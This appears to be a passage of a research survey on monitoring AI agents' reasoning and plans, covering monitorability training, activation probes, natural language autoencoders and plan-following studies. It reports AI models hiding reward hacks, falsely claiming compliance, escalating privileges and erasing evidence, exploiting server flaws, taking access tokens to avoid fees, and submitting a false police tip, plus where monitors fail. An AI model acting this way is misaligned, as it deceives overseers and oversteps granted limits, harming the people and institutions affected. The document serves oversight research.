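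Korbak and colleagues think some forms of grading a model's reasoning could plausibly make it reason more safely, though this is far from clear. They also think a developer might reasonably accept reasoning that is slightly harder to monitor in return for much better behaviour. In Google's run, however, the model's reasoning became less informative and its behaviour apparently got worse.

### Training models to reveal more

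If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. Yan and Hewitt tried to do this in their own experiment without telling the system what the faulty reward was. After a first training run, they showed a language model some of the outputs with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They generated eight descriptions and kept the one that most raised the score of an untrained model. Then they restarted training with that description in half of the prompts, and taught the model to produce the resulting reasoning even when the description was absent.

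The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. In the coding task, the models' reasoning now included statements like "We need to produce buggy solution". The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the models mostly kept misbehaving and became much more open about it. That openness helps verification, but false alarms also increased, especially in the judging task, where the monitor flagged properly trained models whose reasoning mentioned that they should aim for a tie.

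Anwar and colleagues use a more general method, which needs neither examples of misbehaviour nor a monitor's verdict. They train the model so that its reasoning carries as much information as possible about its output. In the notation of information theory, they maximise I(O; Z | X), the amount that the reasoning Z reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt *n* times, and reward each pair of reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ by

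rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output and |oᵢ| is the output's length.

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that led to it, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 given the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of the four is 0.4, so the probability with its own reasoning is twice the average and the reward is positive. If the model had written the same empty phrase every time, all four probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

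The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning rather than the average. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, which would not help a human reader.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had deliberately made less informative:

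- *Shortened reasoning.* One model had learned to reason briefly to save computing costs, and its reasoning had become less complete. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the loss in a combined score for completeness and legibility, and kept 80.2% of the savings. On competition maths, it recovered 23.6%.
- *Concealed failures in code.* A monitor caught 1.4% of one coding model's hacks before the treatment and 37.4% afterwards. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.
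- *Concealed product defects.* A customer-support model denied known defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the treatment and 24.5% afterwards. The monitor caught 39.5% of the deceptive replies before and 93.1% afterwards.

Anwar and colleagues summarise this as recovering most or all of the lost monitorability, which somewhat overstates the results for maths and code. They also applied the method to models that nobody had tampered with. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its response would be safe.

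The training changed what the models did as well as what they wrote. The coding model's hack rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the rate at which it passed all the tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model keeps its strategy and exposes it, from replacement, where it moves to different reasoning and conduct. Most of the coding model's improvement was replacement. This is welcome, but it means the training does more than get an existing agent to describe what it already does. It is still unknown whether the training would work on stronger agents with failures that arose on their own.

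The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whether or not it gives the true cause. For this reason, Anwar and colleagues present monitorability as a weaker goal than faithfulness. They also used Du and colleagues' approach to check whether the reasoning had more influence on the answer. On a set of ethical questions, the share of responses with at least one influential passage rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the reasoning became nearly twice as long. An assistant trained this way might reliably announce that it is about to upload the expense records, but still attribute the choice to accuracy when a planted line was the cause.

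## Reading plans from inside the model

An assistant can announce an upload in its written reasoning but give the wrong cause for it, so some researchers look for the plan in the model's computation instead. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers that each produce 5,376 numbers, or about 333,000 numbers per token. If the assistant has settled on the hosted service before writing anything about it, the choice must be somewhere in those numbers. But a language model, unlike the planning programs described earlier, has no declared list of actions where researchers could look up that choice.

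### Probing and patching

The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict something from activations. To build one for rhymes, they have a model complete many couplets, record the activation h at the end of each first line, and note the word with which the model later ends the second. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each possible word. If the probe does well on new couplets, the activation contained information about the final word before the model wrote it.

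Finding information in a model's activation doesn't show that the model used it. By the end of the first line, the model has just read the word it needs to rhyme with, so traces of that word may be in the activation even if nothing later depends on them. A powerful probe can also compute part of the answer itself. If a probe predicts that the assistant will write to Alice, it may only have learned that reports mentioning Alice usually go to her.

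Patching tests whether the model uses the information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a model a line that ends in "fright", which it might rhyme with "night". They then overwrite one of its activations with the corresponding one from a line that ends in "fear":

h(ℓ, i) from "fright" ← h(ℓ, i) from "fear",

where ℓ is the layer and i the position in the text. If the second line now ends in "appear", the activation influenced the rhyme. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the information or kept another copy elsewhere. A related method, steering, adds something to an activation instead of replacing it.

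*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the value of such tests with a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin, and an internal feature associated with Texas was active while it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If they had misread the feature, the swap would probably have had some other effect.

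### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also found the best-known example of a plan inside a language model. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before writing the next, the model was already considering rhymes such as "rabbit". Lindsey's team traced this by training a substitute that imitates the model but has parts people can inspect. Ma and Rui estimate that training the substitute costs about as much as a second training run.

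Ma and Rui used only probes and patching, on models with up to 70 billion parameters from three open-weight families. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did much better, especially in the largest models.

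The patching results were very different. The table shows how often completions switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at one position. They made 100 attempts per model.

| Model | Patching the last word of the line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

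Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. Patching only its most effective layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time, and Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five small components that copy information from the last word of the line. The other models apparently use that word directly when they need it. A monitor with a good probe would therefore have reported a plan at the line break in several models where changing it made almost no difference. The patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too wide to be a result of the small sample.

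In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used steering and reported implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Ma and Rui, most of the models in that study kept the relevant information at the last word too. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on how planning is defined, since any model that rhymes must use the word it is rhyming with.

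### Paragraphs, routes and purchases

An agent's plan covers much more than one word. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read the whole next paragraph from a model's activations at a paragraph break. In one method, they copied these activations into a second copy of the model that had seen no other text, and let it write. In the other, they trained a simple map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program turned into text.

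They scored the results by similarity to the paragraph that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, actually wrote. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55. A model that saw only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and one that saw nothing scored 0.20. The decoded paragraphs often had the right subject but seldom the right details. Outlines of the whole document were weaker still. In a test on Gemma-2-9B with 20 pairs of topics, there was little sign of the second topic until the model reached the break between the paragraphs. If an assistant works like this, its activations while it summarises the records may contain little information about where it will send the summary.

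Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans of action. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through small mazes, and trained a decoder on 3,000 of its routes. The decoder had to predict ten moves at once, because if it had predicted them one at a time, it could have made up a plausible route from its own earlier guesses.

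The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded just after the model had reasoned about the maze, against 25% for guessing. For longer stretches, it did best with activations from before the reasoning, but still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching a single layer at the positions the decoder reads had no effect on the model's moves. The study therefore shows that the activations contain some information about the route, but not that the model uses it.

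A model can also hold useful information and act against it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of an agent's options would be best, for three models in a maze and a simulated online shop. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by running the model from that click 40 times and averaging the results. The table shows how often the probe and the model disagreed.

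| | Maze | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, model's choice wrong | 34% to 58% | 40% to 44% |
| Model's choice right, probe wrong | Under 2% | 8% to 13% |

Steering the models along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations naturally change when one option becomes better than another, and steered the models along that change instead. This raised the weakest model's success rate in the maze from 14% to 30%. The models evidently contained information that could have improved their choices but often did not use it. A monitor might similarly find that the assistant's activations represent local processing as the better option, and wrongly predict that the records will stay in the building.

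### Turning activations into text

A probe can answer only the question its designer trained it on. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary English without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one as follows:

1. They run the model under study on some text and record an activation h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
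2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages, z.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared difference, L = E‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the correct h, and the verbaliser learns to favour texts that lead to a closer ĥ.

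Reconstruction quality is scored as 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ were 0.50 and L were 0.15, the score would be 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require z to be readable, or even to be about h. In early runs, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the original texts, and penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

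### What the audits found

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine models before release. In one case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's text described the line as a way to mislead whatever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing of the kind. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of the same model gave itself higher privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An ordinary program could have found the macro, but the NLA's text suggested why the model added the false statement.

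In a third case, an agent misreported a tool's result. The researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. The text mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

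Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a controlled test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. Even with an NLA, it succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% with other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned the scoring program.

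### Editing the description

To test whether an NLA had found something that affects the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited its text. For the carrot couplet, the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction in which to steer the model:

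h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and used the edited text to steer the model, it became much more likely to give an odd number.

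Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile and didn't reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model. What the state is called may not matter for predicting one choice, but it matters more if the principal wants to know what the agent would do under different instructions.

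### False details

NLA descriptions also contain fabricated claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the passage the model was processing. The researchers also trained a similar NLA. When a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, this NLA's description included several names, all of them wrong.

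These descriptions can still be informative. A reader who saw only the released NLAs' texts could answer simple questions about the original passage 79% to 86% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several tokens. They advise reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method. But a principal checking a plan needs the details. The principal already knows that the assistant is about to email a report, and needs to find out whether it is going to Alice or Bob.

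Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open-weight models, a combined measure of doubtful claims and bad writing rose with reconstruction quality, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

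The reconstructor only has to work out which activation the text came from. Šekrst and Geld point out that a text can make this possible and still describe the activation wrongly. Suppose the assistant is about to write to Alice. A description that names Alice might give an error of 0.20, and one that names Bob an error of 0.21 (invented figures). The two texts are almost identical, so they lead to almost the same estimate, and training only weakly favors the true one.

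Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The judge scored the NLA's description of a conversation higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made false versions that differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The judge scored the original higher in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. A human monitor would find this harder because, unlike the judge, they could not compare each text with the real activation.

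Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims one at a time in another NLA's descriptions. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect on reconstruction, though the test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. In an artificial setting with known facts, Dingeto also found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor learned to rely on false wording. Denamganaï looked for such codes in the released NLA by having another model reword its texts, and found that reconstruction was almost as good. The main problem with the released NLAs therefore seems to be that false details do so little harm to reconstruction.

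The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the reconstructor must give a single answer, and the average of left and right is zero. Its best guess is no closer than before, so the description doesn't improve the score. They designed a training signal that rewards such partial information, which kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims.

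Bazzani and Mossing tried the more direct remedy of rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in the last part of training. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can also reward only claims that someone can check against the text, whereas a principal most needs to know whether claims about the model's intentions are true.

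### Predicting what would change the agent's mind

The principal may also want to know whether the assistant would still have uploaded the records without the planted instruction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readings of activations help answer such questions. In one example, a model failed in 26 of 30 attempts to say correctly what a short piece of code does. When they renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. They asked another AI system to predict the effect of many such edits, either from the transcript alone or with an NLA or one of two other activation-reading tools.

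None of the tools improved the predictions. The NLA's texts usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similarly, when Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, none of their attempts to improve the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. An NLA might therefore show that the assistant noticed the planted line, but not whether the line made it upload the records.

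### From a rhyme to hours of tool use

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while agents' failures build up over long sequences of steps. A planned rhyme is suitable for study because the model soon writes the word, which shows whether the probe was right. But an agent may work for hours, and each tool result can change what it does next. Part of its plan may be in a to-do list or with another agent, so a single activation may not contain all of it.

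Conditional plans are especially hard to confirm. Suppose researchers decode a plan to upload the records if the local tool fails. If the tool works, the assistant's behaviour won't show whether they decoded the plan correctly. They could make the tool fail in a test, but they would have to think of that condition first, and the assistant might behave differently if it recognised the test. NLA texts showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

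The amount of computation required is another obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Sampling takes less computation but can miss things. In one test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation. The NLA detected this less often than a plain reading of the transcript did, because the researchers had applied it to only 50 of several thousand tokens.

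Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a stretch of text and had the NLA describe the average. This made it easier to detect passages where a model had invented a result after a tool failed, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to detect, because the word showed up mostly at one point and was diluted by the rest of the stretch. The decision to add Bob to an email could be just as brief, so averaging could obscure it too.

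All these methods also need access to the model's activations. A company that rents a closed model cannot inspect them, so it has to rely on the developer to do so and report the results honestly.

### The grant is outside the model

Suppose someone solved all these problems and built a perfect reader. Before the upload, it shows that the assistant intends to send the approved records to the hosted service and believes it has permission. But the company withdrew that permission that morning, and nobody has told the assistant.

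According to Denamganaï's general rule, a monitor that sees only x can establish only those statements about a model that are true in every case that would have produced the same x. The same reasoning applies to the company's grant of permission. The assistant has received the same text whether or not the company has withdrawn the grant, so the assistant's activations are the same in both cases, and any reader that works from them must give the same answer.

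The reading would still help the principal interpret what happened:

| | Grant in force | Grant withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant believes it has permission | Authorised upload | Overreach by mistake |
| The assistant believes it has no permission | Authorised upload, though the assistant was willing to break a limit | Knowing overreach |

A mistaken assistant needs up-to-date information, while one that knowingly exceeds its limits may need to be taken out of service. With a perfect reader, the principal could identify which row applies, but finding the right column requires checking the company's records.

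## Whether the agent carries out the plan it stated

Once an agent starts work, the principal can compare what it said with what it does, without looking inside the model. The assistant preparing Alice's report could fail this comparison at three points:

- *From reasoning to decision.* It notes that the file fits the local tool and that it should then work locally, but concludes that it will upload the records.
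- *From decision to next action.* It announces that it will work locally, then calls the hosted service.
- *From plan to trace.* It planned to read the records, summarise them, get a review and mail the result. Its trace, the sequence of actions it actually took, contains no review.

Unlike faithfulness tests, these comparisons don't show what caused a decision. They only show whether the agent's words and actions fit together.

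### One decision at a time

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied single decisions by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another. Poker is convenient because a simple rule gives a reference move for every decision. A player estimates its equity, roughly its chance of winning the pot, and compares this with the price of staying in:

pot odds = call / (pot + call).

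With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/(15 + 10) = 0.40. Under Wang's rule, the player folds if its equity is below the pot odds, raises if its equity is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise calls.

In one version, each model reasoned in prose, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then gave its move in a fixed format that the simulator carried out. The move contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though only 62% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses contained a usable label.

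Wang also had a program infer the decision from the prose by taking the last phrase such as "should raise" or "best to call". By this method, Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time. But a model often mentions several moves before settling on one. Suppose it writes that it should raise, although against a stronger opponent it would be best to call, and then raises. The program records a decision to call and wrongly counts a contradiction. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. Most of the 26.4% was therefore measurement error. A monitor that guesses an agent's intentions from its prose could go wrong in the same way, and asking the agent for a labelled decision is an easy remedy.

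The models had more trouble getting from their reasoning to a decision. In a separate run, Haiku had to write down its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision, each on its own line. Its decision matched the reference move only 62.1% of the time. Wang could analyse 653 of the errors:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
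| The decision contradicted the rule Haiku had just written | 33.4% |
| The hand was a close call | 28.8% |

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its own rule was to raise if its equity was above 0.217, but it decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 218 decisions that contradicted the rule, all but one were more cautious than the rule required. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications, the share of its decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner seldom had this problem, which accounted for 8.4% of its errors.

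These are errors even if Wang's rule is bad poker, because Haiku's decision is compared with the rule as Haiku itself stated it. A principal therefore has more reason to trust "I am now going to upload the file" than "I will upload the file only if it is too big". The assistant will probably act on a decision it has just announced, but it may not reach the decision that its stated rule implies. Wang tested only poker, so there is no reason to expect an office assistant to err on the side of caution too.

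### From the plan to the whole trace

A plan has many steps, and the agent receives new information after each one. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, tested three open-weight models on four benchmarks. Each model first wrote a plan, then worked one action at a time in the usual ReAct loop. The plan stayed in the model's context, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

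A program then looked for the declared steps p₁, …, pₙ among the actions a₁, a₂, … in the trace. The plan counted as preserved if there were positions

i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ, such that the action at position iₖ carries out step pₖ.

Every step the program could score had to appear in the declared order, but the agent could take other actions in between. The table shows how often this happened.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
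|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but this leaves out Gemma 4's result on SWE-bench Verified. Including it widens the range to 12–45%. The WebArena figures are higher but less certain, because the paper's text gives them as 65.6% to 69.1%, which does not match its table.

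Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73.3% of plans with up to three steps, 39.2% of those with four or five, 31.2% with six or seven, and 10.0% with eight to ten. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. If each step had a 90% chance of going to plan, the agent would keep to about 73% of three-step plans and about 39% of nine-step plans. The actual decline was much steeper, perhaps because longer plans belong to harder tasks, where the agent meets more surprises.

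The checking program probably exaggerates the decline too. If it misses that an action carries out a step, it counts the whole plan as broken, and this mistake is more likely in a long plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld traces. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other. Even people who read the whole trace often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between short and long plans is too large to ignore.

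### Making the agent follow the plan

Oota and colleagues also tried systems in which a program controls the order of the steps and the model carries them out, so the work follows the planned structure by design. This raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified.

The 92% comes from a system that writes several plans, carries out each one and keeps the best result. It had more attempts than the ordinary agent, and nobody could use it for a task like Alice's report, because she would receive the report several times. A system that breaks the task into smaller goals, without repeated attempts, still reached 84%. But a principal who approves a plan in advance would probably want the system that writes one plan and follows it without changes. With DeepSeek-V4, that system succeeded on 56% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly more than the ordinary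 agent. On WebArena it succeeded on 37%, compared with 47% for the ordinary agent.

Holding an agent to a fixed plan makes it more predictable but not always more successful, and the agent may still not finish the plan. On ALFWorld, the three models completed every step of their fixed plans within the limits in only 54% to 73% of tasks. Another of the systems revises the remaining plan after each step. It always follows its current plan, but after a few revisions this may no longer be the plan the principal read.

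The principal can't easily tell from the plan which tasks will succeed. When another model graded the quality of the ALFWorld plans, the grades had almost no correlation with success (no stronger than 0.181).

### Why both studies can be right

An agent that contradicts its stated decision less than 2% of the time may seem unlikely to abandon most of its plans, and failures of the kind Wang measured could not explain why an agent would do so. If an agent failed to act on 0.7% of its decisions, it would still carry out every decision in a six-step plan about 96% of the time.

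But the studies measured different things. In the poker game, the model wrote its decision and its move in the same response, with no new information between them. The agents in the other study had to follow a plan through many rounds of new results. An agent can do exactly what it has just decided at each step and still depart from its plan.

If the local tool crashes, for example, the assistant may decide to use the hosted service, say so in its reasoning and upload the file. Its action matches its latest decision, but the principal approved an earlier decision and may never see the new one. If the assistant stated a labelled decision before each action, it would give an accurate warning, but only moments before the upload, and a person or an automated monitor would have to be watching.

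The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the studies suggest that step-by-step consistency is weak evidence of whether an agent will keep to a long plan.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

An agent might depart from its plan because the plan stops influencing it, even while the text is still in front of it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this in Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, on 80 ALFWorld tasks. They asked the model for a plan before its second action and let it carry on. Then they replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and compared the model's activations before each action in the two versions:

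contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without).

The contrast is 0 when the two activations point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a fall by a factor of 4.1. In a smaller Llama model, it fell by a factor of 5.6.

This does not show that the model forgot the plan, because any inserted message might have produced part of the difference. The version with the plan has a longer history, its later text sits at different positions, and the model has just answered an extra question. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to insert irrelevant text of the same length, or the same plan with its steps shuffled, and they did neither.

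The version without the plan still contains the thoughts that the model wrote with the plan in view. If one of them was "next I heat the potato, as planned", that version includes part of the plan after all. The contrast may therefore have fallen because both versions contained parts of the plan. The contrast did not fall in every model, however. It grew over time in an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before each action.

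Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent's history grows too long and the software deletes old messages. With its full history, the Llama agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. When the software kept only the basic instructions and the four latest messages, success dropped to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well did not help: success was 20.7%. Reminders of the plan raised it only to 24.7%.

They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate margins of error for these rates. Still, the gap between full and shortened histories is large, and it makes sense that a plan alone would not close it. A plan to put the cup in the cabinet is little help to an agent that has lost the message with the cup's location. For the same reason, pinning an approved plan to the top of an agent's instructions may not be enough to keep the agent following it.

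### When a departure matters

A departure from the plan is not necessarily a breach of the agent's limits. In the report example, the grant covers the approved records and one reviewed report to Alice. The assistant could depart from its plan in several ways:

| Departure | What the assistant does | Does it break a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reordering | Reads April's records before March's, although the plan lists March first | No |
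| Justified replanning | Splits the file and summarises the parts locally after the local tool crashes | No |
| Forgetting a detail | Leaves out a chart that the plan mentioned | No, though the report is worse |
| Forgetting a condition | Mails the report to Alice without the review | Yes |
| Overreach | Sends a copy to Bob as well | Yes |

The order check that Oota and colleagues used doesn't distinguish harmless reordering from overreach. If the plan lists March and April as separate steps, the assistant fails the check for harmlessly reordering them. If the assistant carries out every planned step in order and also mails Bob, it passes, because the check ignores extra actions. The low preservation rates therefore show that a principal can't rely on a plan to list what will happen, but they don't measure how often agents overreach.

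To tell justified replanning from overreach, a reviewer needs the agent's grant of authority as well as its plan and the trace of its actions, since even an upload that the task requires could be unauthorised. Deciding whether a changed plan needs fresh authorisation is part of checking plans against limits.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the more serious kind of departure. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

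In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts several examples. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, discovered a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the fee.

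In the best-known case, by contrast, no restriction blocked the agent. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, and submitted the form. The site gave no description. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

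The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. The model may therefore have followed its instructions literally while doing something that nobody at Anthropic wanted. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic believes that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. The company also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

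The false tip did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. But by Bot Mutiny's account, Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks after Claude submitted it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

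Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not report the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show what these models can do when they meet an obstacle or a gap in their instructions, but not how often they do it.

### What a plan could have revealed

The timing of the plan would have mattered a great deal. Before the test began, Haiku did not know which page it would get, so an honest plan could have said only that it would open a page, think of a task and perform it. That would not have alerted anyone to a false police tip. If Haiku had written a new plan after reading the page, "fill in the tip form with an invented sighting and submit it" would have given a reviewer an obvious reason to stop it. But Haiku could also have written "complete the form on the page",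 which would have been equally true and much less alarming.

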